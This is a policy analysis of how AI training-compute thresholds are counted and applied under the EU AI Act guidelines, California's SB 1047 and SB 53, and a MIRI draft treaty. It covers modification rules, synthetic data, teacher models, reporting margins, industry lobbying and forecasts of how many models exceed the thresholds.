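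The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the EU threshold. Training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so under the rule a firm that modifies it becomes a provider only if it adds more than about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A firm that adds 2.5 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold. But the firm isn't a provider by the one-third criterion, and the original developer didn't do the extra training. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the modified model can reach 1.33 × 10^25 before the rule applies. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider, but it would have to justify that decision.

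### California's fixed limit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. A firm that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. At Jack Clark's early 2024 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so the cost condition would have made no difference until prices fell by about half.

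| Original model | EU limit for a modifier (FLOP) | SB 1047 limit (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.27 × 10^25 | None, because the original isn't covered |
| A model with 1.2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 |

The bill's limit would have been lower than a third of the original compute for every model it covered, and the difference would have been greater for larger models. The bill would also have required a state agency to set new limits from 2027.

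The larger difference concerns modifications below the limit. SB 1047 called a modified copy a "covered model derivative" and would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't pose unreasonable risks. The developer's safety tests would also have had to cover what others might do to the model after release. These duties would have given the original developer a reason to think about small modifications, but they would also have made developers of open models responsible for work they couldn't control.

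However, the final wording seems to contain a mistake. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $10,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters can hardly have intended this, since cheap fine-tuning is the kind most people can afford.

After the veto, Governor Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The law that followed has no separate limit for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power. On the natural reading, a firm that adds 10^24 operations to someone else's model, trained with 2 × 10^26, isn't a frontier developer, because it didn't do most of the training itself.

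### Small amounts of training, large changes

The one-third rule works well only if large changes to a model take a lot of compute, and the evidence on post-training is against this. Reinforcement learning more than quadrupled the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition, to 71%. The highest estimate of the compute this took is 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than a third of the base model's compute (1.1 × 10^24 FLOP). Another firm that did the same work on DeepSeek's published base model would therefore not have become a provider under the rule, although most people would call the change significant.

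Some useful training takes far less compute. The preference training of Tülu 405B took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, and a third of its base model's compute is about 25,000 times that. Tülu's average score rose by only three points, but Erben and colleagues warn that such methods can greatly improve specific capabilities that matter for systemic risk. Casper and colleagues also note that modest further development can substantially alter a highly capable model, and they suggest that a second, lower threshold like SB 1047's may appeal to regulators. But SB 1047's limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would also have missed R1-Zero and Tülu.

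The Commission can best defend the rule as a way to allocate legal duties, not to detect danger. Thousands of firms fine-tune models, and most of them couldn't carry out the tests that the Act requires of a provider. The Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit will change systemic risk, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. That is probably true when a firm adapts a model for ordinary customer service, but it is much less convincing when the firm uses a new reinforcement learning method that the original provider has never seen.

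### Asking whether behaviour has changed

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose testing the modified model directly. The test would be the same whoever made the change, whereas the Commission's answer depends on whether the original developer or another firm did the training. Their study is in the same JRC collection as the one by Erben and colleagues.

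Their preferred method gives each model a score in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

distance = |change in score 1| + |change in score 2| + |change in score 3| + |change in score 4|.

If one update raises the first score by one point and the next raises the second by one point, each update moves the model by 1, and together they move it by 2. This makes the measure suitable for a series of small updates that would not attract attention individually. A measure that used only the largest change in any one score would give 1 for each update and 1 for both together. Adding up the changes also has a limit, because an update that reverses an earlier one reduces the distance.

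A second method compares how the two models answer the same multiple-choice questions. It uses the probabilities they give to each option and corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If observed agreement is 0.8 and chance agreement is 0.5, the similarity is 0.6. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the domain scores because similarity depends heavily on the choice of questions. It can also show a big change when a model merely gets different questions right.

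Neither method is ready for use in law. The study sets no threshold for either and describes that choice as a policy decision. The domain scores also don't measure what a model is inclined to do. A firm could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests while barely changing its abilities, and therefore its scores. The study leaves that problem to future work. A regulator can apply these tests only once the modified model exists, whereas a firm can work out before training starts whether it will exceed a compute limit.

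Compute could substitute for testing if it predicted changes in behaviour, but Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that experiments are needed to establish whether it does. They propose applying one training method at a time, in varying amounts, to several models and measuring how well the compute used predicts the change in domain scores. Results could differ by method, since some kinds of fine-tuning adjust only a small set of added parameters and use much less compute. Removing a skill is also much easier than adding one. The European Commission had already adopted its one-third figure, which it bases on an "expectation" and not on any experiment it cites. The Commission (2025) says the JRC work informed its guidelines, but the guidelines use compute as a substitute for testing without checking how well it predicts changes in behaviour.

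### Chains of firms

Several firms can modify the same model in turn. Suppose firm B adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B, just under the limit of a third of the original compute, and publishes the result. Firm C then adds another 1.2 × 10^25. Together they have added 63% of the original compute, but neither has added more than a third. The guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up, or whether C's "original model" is Meta's version or B's. If it is B's, C's limit rises to 1.67 × 10^25. A firm could also divide its work into two rounds and argue that each is a separate modification. A sound rule would count all compute added since the last version that had a responsible provider.

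Firms can also split the work deliberately. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another continues training it with 2 × 10^24. If the second company acts on behalf of the first, the European Commission counts both runs as a single lifecycle of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. If the second company acts independently, the one-third rule applies, and it isn't a provider because it used less than a third of the original compute. A subsidiary that follows its parent's instructions should clearly count as acting on the parent's behalf. When a consortium develops a model, the coordinator is usually the provider, but the Commission decides case by case.

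Fine-tuning through an online interface is harder to classify. The customer supplies the data, but the developer keeps the parameters and runs the training on its own chips. The Commission suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification. If the developer is held to have made it, the customer's fine-tuning could count as part of the lifecycle of the developer's model.

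SB 53 includes affiliated companies in its revenue test but not in its compute test. If a parent trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and its subsidiary adds another 6 × 10^25, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but each company could claim that it used less than 10^26 itself. A court might reject such an obvious manoeuvre. SB 1047 had a better safeguard because it defined a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert".

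Casper and colleagues similarly treat several companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They want to stop partners from passing a model between them through published checkpoints and each counting only its own share of the training compute. Their definition wouldn't cover companies with an informal understanding, and they accept that crowdsourced projects need more detailed rules.

They need this safeguard because they would exempt the compute used to produce free, openly available resources. A firm that downloads Llama and trains it with another 10^24 FLOP would count only the 10^24. They would exempt the earlier compute because records of how open models and data were produced are often inconsistent, and because anyone can already use these resources without effort. On this view, regulators should look at what the firm adds. That is reasonable for an independent firm, though R1-Zero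 shows that a small addition can matter a lot.

The exemption would also let a developer publish its own half-finished model, download it again and count only the later training. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that the exemption exclude resources the same developer released recently, for instance within six months before it began developing the new model. If a developer publishes a base model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and starts a further 10^24 FLOP of training three months later, the total is 2.1 × 10^25. If it waits seven months, the total is only 10^24, which leaves out 95% of the compute. Seven months is a long delay at the frontier, but a developer with several models in progress could plan around it. The Commission sets no such time limit, so a developer that continues training from its own parameters must count the compute used to produce them, however old they are.

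## Which firms each counting rule would favour

The same model can be above or below a threshold depending on which of its developer's activities count. Suppose a developer does the following work for one model. The figures are hypothetical.

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 3 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, including the model's attempts | 2 × 10^24 |
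| Running a teacher model | 5 × 10^23 |
| Training that teacher | 4 × 10^25 |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | 1.5 × 10^25 |

Assume also that the synthetic data could train other models, that the teacher supplies probabilities, and that only the staff learnt anything from the abandoned work. The totals are then:

| Rule | What counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages only | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^24 |
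| Erben and colleagues | The training stages and running the teacher | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| European Commission | The training stages, running the teacher and the synthetic data | 1.15 × 10^25 |
| Everything | All six items | 6.65 × 10^25 |

The model is below the EU threshold of 10^25 if only the training stages count or if the JRC study's test is used. It is above the threshold under the Commission's rule, and far above it if everything counts. The Commission's total is higher than the JRC's because it includes the synthetic data, although that is less than 5% of all the compute. The Commission exempts training the teacher and the abandoned work, which together make up 83%.

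The 30% margin that the European Commission (2025) allows could also put the model back below the threshold. If the true total is 1.15 × 10^25 and the developer reports 9 × 10^24, the report is 2.5 × 10^24 too low, which is within the margin of 2.7 × 10^24 (30% of the reported figure). A true total of almost 1.3 × 10^25 could likewise be reported as just under 10^25.

A developer that has calculated 1.15 × 10^25 can't honestly report 9 × 10^24, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement. But some totals depend on guesses. Suppose the developer bought the synthetic data from a seller that kept one sample in ten. If the developer assumes the seller kept six in ten, it will estimate 5 × 10^23 for the data instead of 3 × 10^24, and its total will be 9 × 10^24. The developer must document this assumption, but the Commission would need the seller's records to disprove it.

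The same threshold matters in American investment law. *Beyond FLOPs*, an article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn from the law firm Cravath, describes a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology companies. The rule prohibits certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and requires investors to notify the Treasury of certain others above 10^23. If the hypothetical developer were Chinese, an American investor might only have to notify the Treasury under a narrow count but have to abandon the deal under a broad one.

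### Six kinds of developer

The effect of each rule depends on how a developer works. In the next table, which is also hypothetical, every model totals 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule, but the developers reach that total in different ways.

| Developer | Its work (10^24 FLOP) | Training stages only | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a large unreleased teacher | As in the example above | 8.0 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 6.65 × 10^25 |
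| Trains from scratch | Pre-training 9.5, reinforcement learning 2, abandoned work 15 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 2.65 × 10^25 |
| Builds on open weights | Downloads a model trained with 9, adds 2.5, abandons 1 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Relies on reinforcement learning | Pre-training 3.5, reinforcement learning 8, abandoned work 15 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 2.65 × 10^25 |
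| Enters late, with few failures | Pre-training 9.5, reinforcement learning 2, abandoned work 1 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Uses 8-bit chips | Same as training from scratch | 1.15 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^25 | 2.65 × 10^25 |

The developer with a large unreleased teacher is the only one that falls below 10^25 FLOP under the two narrower rules. It also gains most from the Commission's exemption for training teachers, which removes 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 60% of its total compute. One reason for the exemption is that the student's developer may not know the teacher's compute, but this applies only to someone else's teacher. For a firm's own teacher, the exemption depends only on the argument that the full count would overstate what the student can do.

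A developer that trains from scratch, with no teacher and no synthetic data, gains only from the exclusion of abandoned work. Under the JRC test, it could get below the threshold by replacing some of its pre-training with synthetic data. Under the Commission's rule that wouldn't help, but paying people to write the data would. If the developer in the first example replaced its synthetic data with human writing, its total would fall from 1.15 × 10^25 to 8.5 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues point out that human data is expensive but avoids the large amount of compute needed to generate cheaper synthetic data. Counting synthetic data therefore favours firms that can afford writers or already own large archives of text. The paper also proposes a separate threshold for cost, so that a firm can't escape regulation by spending on people instead of chips.

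The order of the rules is reversed for a firm that builds on a downloaded open-weight model. Casper and colleagues' rule counts the most of a developer's own work, but it exempts existing open resources, so this firm's total is only 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's rule puts the modified model above 10^25 FLOP, but the firm doesn't count as a provider under the one-third criterion.

The reason for exempting open resources is that anyone can already use them, which is persuasive when the exemption helps a small company. But a frontier developer could also start from Llama 3.1 405B, add 9 × 10^24 FLOP and count only the addition, although the finished model took about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The reason applies equally to both firms, so excluding the frontier developer would require a further condition based on the size of the original model or of the firm.

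**Reinforcement learning.** Every rule in the table counts the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, so this developer gets no advantage from them. Under a rule that counted only parameter updates, its total would be 5.3 × 10^24, less than half the total under the Commission's rule, if the model generated ten tokens for each one it learned from. The Commission's rule does favour this developer by not counting the training of a separate reward model.

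The timing of notification also changed between the Commission's draft and final guidelines. Under the AI Office's April 2025 draft, a developer would have estimated only its pre-training compute before starting the main run. This developer's estimate would have been 3.5 × 10^24, so it would not have had to notify until later. Under the final guidelines, it would estimate the cumulative total, which is over the threshold from the start.

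If abandoned work counts, an established developer has a total of 2.65 × 10^25 and a late entrant 1.25 × 10^25, although both did the same amount of training for the models they released. Excluding abandoned work cuts the established developer's total by 57% and the entrant's by 8%, so it favours firms that explore a lot, while counting everything favours firms that can copy methods others have already tested. But a newcomer may fail more often than an experienced firm, which would reverse the effect.

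The reason for excluding failed experiments is that they don't make a model more dangerous, and this holds whichever firms benefit. The Commission helps newcomers separately, by promising in its guidelines "particular consideration" for providers that had no model with systemic risk on the market before August 2025.

**Low-precision chips.** The developer with 8-bit chips has the same totals as the one that trains from scratch, because all the published rules count an operation once whatever its precision. It would gain from a limit on chip-hours. It would also gain if regulators counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, which would reduce a total of 1.15 × 10^25 to 5.75 × 10^24. The reason for counting them equally is that precision hardly affects what a model can do, and this applies to every developer, whatever chips it uses. The discount that Erben and colleagues suggest for one-bit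 models would cut the same total much further, to about 3 × 10^23.

These advantages can change how developers work. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds put pressure on developers to use methods that need little compute, and may discourage research into methods that need a lot now but would prove valuable later. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn make a similar point and add that a developer might stop training just below a threshold, leaving its model more error-prone than it needed to be. Neither work includes an example of a developer doing this. A commercial developer would lose sales by releasing a worse model, so the risk is probably greatest where a small change in accounting or method is enough to stay below the threshold.

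### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the same month the Forum published its brief on measuring training compute. The Forum's members train many of the models that thresholds are meant to cover, so they have a direct interest in how regulators count. The brief attributes its seven principles to "expert consensus" but doesn't name the experts.

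Casper and colleagues describe the Forum as representing industry interests, and argue that several of its exclusions would let developers hide large parts of their work. They have ties of their own to the Future of Life Institute, where one of them works and from which the rest have fellowships, so both sides' rules need to be judged on the reasons given for them.

Casper and colleagues object to excluding recomputation from the count, but the exclusion is justified whoever benefits, because repeating a calculation can't make a model more capable. The exclusion also helps developers with little memory at least as much as it helps the Forum's richest members.

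The Frontier Model Forum says it excludes discarded versions because the final model doesn't explicitly include their information. That reason would apply equally to a university laboratory. But it also suggests that synthetic data and a teacher's outputs should count, since information from both does enter the final model. The brief has no rule for either. If neither counts, the model in the first example totals 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If generating the data and running the teacher count, the total is 1.15 × 10^25, and if the teacher's training also counts, it is 5.15 × 10^25.

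Nothing published explains the omission. The brief appeared before OpenAI released o1, so the lack of discussion of large-scale reinforcement learning is unsurprising. Timing explains the omission of synthetic data less well, because the European Parliament had approved the AI Act, which has a recital on synthetic data generation, two months before the brief appeared. The members may have disagreed, or the Forum may have wanted to keep the brief short. The omission would benefit any developer that uses a lot of synthetic data, whether or not it is a member, and it is not evidence of intent.

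The brief has been influential partly because there were few alternatives. Casper and colleagues knew of only one other public set of counting guidelines, the Commission's draft. Erben and colleagues' agreement with the Forum is weak evidence of the growing consensus they describe, because they had used the Forum's document as a baseline. The AI Office's draft also contained the Forum's 5% allowance for approximations, which the Commission later replaced with the 30% margin.

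### What firms asked the Commission for

The AI Office published its draft on 22 April 2025 and accepted comments until 22 May. The responses show that firms have different interests in how regulators count compute, because those that train large models face different problems from those that adapt them.

The most detailed requests about counting are in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register. It asks the Commission to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data and to raise the threshold for systemic risk to 10^26. Either change would move the first example's model below the threshold.

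The submission gives two reasons for excluding synthetic data generation from the compute count. Developers rarely train on a whole generated data set, and they can't isolate the compute behind the parts they do use. The first reason is weak if the developer needed the unused samples to find the good ones. The second is stronger for data that a developer bought or collected from many sources. But a developer of any size can record the compute when it generates data on its own chips.

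The *Consultation Response* (2025) from AFME, a European financial markets association, puts the case for banks, which mostly adapt other firms' models. AFME accepted the draft's threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models. It mainly wanted fine-tuning to be treated as an ordinary business activity that doesn't make a bank a provider. It also complained that developers are sometimes unwilling to disclose their compute, which leaves banks unable to tell which duties they have. More disclosure would help banks, but developers may regard these figures as trade secrets.

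The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, objected to a rigid compute threshold, warning that it could misidentify which companies the law covers (BSA, 2025). In its submission, the association asked for a more flexible, risk-based approach and proportionate rules for downstream providers.

The Commission published its final guidelines on 18 July. Several of the changes affect who has to comply:

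| Subject | April draft | July guidelines | Who gains from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a model is general-purpose | Presumed above 10^22 FLOP | Indicated above 10^23 | Developers of small models |
| Limit for another firm's modification | A third of the threshold | A third of the original model's compute | Firms that modify large models |
| Modification that takes a model past 10^25 | Modifier takes on systemic-risk duties if it can know the total | No such rule | Firms that build on models just below 10^25 |
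| Original developer's later training | Can create a new model | Same model | Developers that update old models |
| Research and experiments | Excluded if done before the main run | Excluded if only people learn from them | Depends on when the work took place |
| Public synthetic data | No exemption | Exempt | Developers that use it |
| Training a teacher | Not mentioned | Exempt | Developers with large teachers |

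The move from 10^22 to 10^23 follows a change in the Commission's examples. The AI Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data is general-purpose, so the Commission looked at how much compute such models take. The AI Office's draft used four models, trained with between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The final guidelines drop the two smallest and add six others, trained with between 1.3 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One of the dropped models was trained on 3 trillion tokens, while two of the added ones were trained on 36 trillion.

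If developers now train small models on much more text, the higher threshold fits the purpose better. The result still depends on which models the Commission chose, and the Commission gives no method for choosing them beyond their size and wide use. One of the two models it kept, an image generator, is right at the new threshold. The draft estimated its compute at 1.2 × 10^23 by assuming 56% utilisation, while the final guidelines assume 50% and round the result to 10^23. The change mainly benefits small developers, universities and firms with modest models. It makes no difference to a developer near 10^25, whose model uses a hundred times as much compute.

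The new limit for modifications matters much more to firms that adapt models. The draft set the limit at a third of the threshold, while the final rule sets it at a third of the original model's compute, although Orrick describes it as unchanged. For ordinary provider duties, the draft's limit was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A bank would have reached it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 1.2 billion tokens. Under the final rule, the bank can use about 5.2 trillion tokens before reaching the limit. AFME didn't get a complete exemption for fine-tuning, but the new limit comes close to one for large models whose compute is public.

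The Commission also dropped a test that would have closed the gap just below 10^25. Under the draft, a firm that took a model from 9 × 10^24 to 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP would have had systemic-risk duties if it knew, or could be expected to know, the original figure. The AI Office argued that without the test nobody would have assessed the risks, because the original model was below the threshold. The lobby-register submission objected that a small firm could become responsible for a powerful model after a very minor change. Both arguments are sound, and neither depends on the size of the firm that benefits. The Commission could have kept the test and exempted very small modifications.

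The original developer gains from a different change, because its later training no longer creates a new model and it can keep the 2027 deadline for older models. It would lose this advantage if it did a new large pre-training run, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025).

The exemption for training teacher models may be the largest change. The draft didn't mention distillation, but Casper and colleagues read it as counting them. On that reading, the total for the first example would have fallen from 5.15 × 10^25 under the draft to 1.15 × 10^25 under the final guidelines. A developer that read the draft more narrowly would have seen no change.

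Some of the changes match industry requests, but the timing alone doesn't show that the requests caused them. The Commission kept synthetic data in the count despite the objection, and it raised the limit for general-purpose models although AFME had accepted the lower one. It did not change the 10^25 threshold, which would have required a separate legal act.

### Should safety work count?

Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for national security risks. They worry that counting this work would give developers a reason to do less of it. They recognise that firms may present ordinary development as safety work, so they would require a detailed justification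 that an auditor can check.

Erben and colleagues oppose an exemption for safety training. They argue that safety training is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities, and that safety techniques can make a model more capable. For instance, training a model to follow instructions can make it both less likely to produce harmful answers and much more useful. An exemption would make compute totals harder to compare, because each developer would decide differently what counts as safety training.

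The European Commission exempts purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and attempts to make a model misbehave, but counts all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates. Refusal training therefore counts, even if it doesn't make the model more capable.

The amounts of compute involved support the Commission's approach. Suppose the developer in the first example used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute, to train its model to refuse dangerous requests. Exempting this would lower the total from 1.15 × 10^25 to 1.14 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold of 10^25. To get below the threshold, the developer would have to classify more than 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP as safety work, which is over three quarters of its reinforcement learning. The exemption would therefore mainly help developers that mislabel other training as safety work.

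The incentive to skip safety training arises only for a model very close to the threshold. If a developer's total is 9.98 × 10^24 FLOP, another 6 × 10^22 FLOP of refusal training will take it over. The developer could make room by cutting pre-training by less than 1%, but if pre-training is already complete, the easiest way to stay below the threshold is to skip the safety training. The lobby-register submission made a similar point about firms that modify other companies' models. Exempting refusal training up to, say, 1% of the total could solve this, and that is too little to hide a significant gain in compute.

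Testing can take a lot of compute, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. For Kyutai's Moshi, 11% of the compute went to work that included safety analyses. If all testing counted, a developer that tested thoroughly could have a noticeably higher total than one that didn't, even if their models were identical. Exempting tests removes this penalty for every kind of developer, as long as they don't use the test results as training data.

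## Setting, revising and checking a threshold in a treaty

A national threshold can be rough. If a developer's count is 20% too low, the regulator may miss a report, but it can still demand the records, fine the developer or, in the EU, designate the model anyway. A treaty that bans training above a set amount of compute, or allows it only under licence, has no regulator with that kind of power over both sides. Each government has to judge from the evidence it can get whether its rival is keeping to the limit, and if it decides the rival is cheating, it will be tempted to cheat too.

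Small errors therefore do more damage than their size suggests, because a rival government can't tell whether they were honest. With the European Commission's 30% margin, a country could declare just under a limit of 10^24 FLOP and train a model with almost 1.3 × 10^24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year, so 30% more compute is equivalent to only about three months of progress.

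Limits on nuclear tests were also hard to check. A 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but each had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. The United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations for years, and the treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two had agreed on closer measurement.

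### The numbers in treaty proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has three thresholds:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans any training run.
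- Above 10^23 FLOP, it bans further training of an existing model.
- Above 10^22 FLOP, it requires a report and approval before a run starts.

The main ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24, would have been illegal, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will make future models trained with 10^24 FLOP stronger than today's. They describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

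The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to changes to models that are already public. Governments can't recall these models, but they may be able to stop large changes to them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how much this limit depends on the method of counting. The older estimate puts its reinforcement learning at 7 × 10^23 FLOP, well over the limit. The chip-hours DeepSeek later published imply at most 7 × 10^22, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and typical utilisation. If the lower figure is right, a country could still turn a public base model into a reasoning model, provided the inspectors approved.

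| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| Effect | Testing and security duties | Mostly transparency duties | Ban |
| Unit | A model over its lifecycle | A model with its developer's later training | A training run |
| 8-bit operations | Count in full | No special rule | Count in full |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
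| Failed runs | Exempt if only people learn from them | Not mentioned | Each is a run like any other |

Under the draft's unusual rule on number formats, a developer would convert its operations into 16-bit equivalents and report either that figure or the raw count, whichever is higher. On the natural reading, a 32-bit operation counts as two. An 8-bit operation counts as one, even though converting it would give only a half, so the count is not reduced for low-precision chips.

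The draft counts compute by run, which avoids the argument over failed runs. A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is illegal whether or not the developer keeps the result. This suits a ban, which has to stop a run before anyone knows how it will turn out. But counting by run makes it easier to split the work. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then train it further in ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 each. Every run is below its limit, although the total is 1.8 × 10^24, and the definitions don't specify whether successive rounds are added together. Each round needs approval, however, so an inspector who noticed the pattern could refuse.

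Synthetic data and teacher models leave a larger gap. The draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which excludes generating text. Existing models could keep running under the agreement, so a country could use a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP to write the training data for a new one trained with just under 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues rely on other controls here. Developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing at the site.

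An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would also have imposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with provisions borrowed from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. It noted that few people had written concrete treaty texts despite wide interest in the idea.

### How many models a fixed number catches

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed fixed thresholds by 2028. They worked in three steps:

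1. They projected the world's total AI compute. One source suggested growth of 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times. They gave the lower figure three times the weight, which comes to about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of it.

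They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. For example, the largest model's share of each year's training compute ranged from about 5% to 50%. The table gives the median number of models by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
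| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning also applied the method to 2020–2023, and the true counts all fell within its ranges. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds, because they took the trends from data that included those years.

The public record since then is too thin for a proper test. By mid-2025, when its list ends, Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10^25, already just inside the range for the end of that year. Above 10^26, the list includes only Grok 3 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4. Adding Grok 4 makes three, and GPT-4.5 may be a fourth, which fits the range for 2025. The range for the end of 2026 starts at 12. Public information doesn't show that many models, but developers now disclose so little that there could be.

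There are signs that the forecast for 10^26 is too high. Total compute has grown about as fast as Kumar and Manning assumed, at least at OpenAI, where Epoch AI estimates that capacity quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, but the largest known run has not kept pace. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, somebody should have completed a run of nearly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by 17 months after Grok 4, but no such run is public. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers an explanation: xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model of its time, but it wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals, and the big companies were using a lot of compute for experiments to find better training methods.

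Another forecast has the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its projections for 2027 range from 10 models in the pessimistic scenario to 80 in the optimistic one.

Both forecasts leave out much of what a treaty body would have to deal with. They cover only notable, publicly known models, and Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 make a single entry. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would also see experiments. For example, Hugging Face's abandoned first attempt at training SmolLM3, a small model, used 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP and would have needed American and Chinese approval.

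### Moving the number

More efficient training is a reason to lower a limit. If the operations needed for a given capability fall to a third each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP meant to hold capability constant has to fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two, and 10^22 after a little over four. The size of computer that inspectors need to watch shrinks at the same rate. MIRI's draft exempts groups of chips equivalent to 16 H100s or fewer, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. After two and a half years, one H100 could do what 16 did at the start.

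Scher and colleagues conclude that a compute limit can't last unless governments also restrict research into better algorithms, though they admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. Their argument is hard to reject if the aim is to hold capability constant for decades, because the alternative is to monitor ordinary computers. Revising the limit by a formula based on average progress would not be enough, because progress comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 by itself.

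Limited inspection capacity is a reason to raise the threshold. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and the number of runs above 10^22 FLOP, including experiments, must be far larger. If there were 1,000 such runs a year, and each took one American and one Chinese inspector a week, the work would require about 45 full-time inspectors, which two large governments could easily afford. With 50,000 runs a year, they would need more than 2,000 inspectors who could read training code and whom both governments trusted, and such people are scarce.

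Separate compute thresholds for the ban and for monitoring reduce the conflict. The parties can then lower the ban threshold as training becomes more efficient, without lowering the monitoring threshold further than inspectors can manage.

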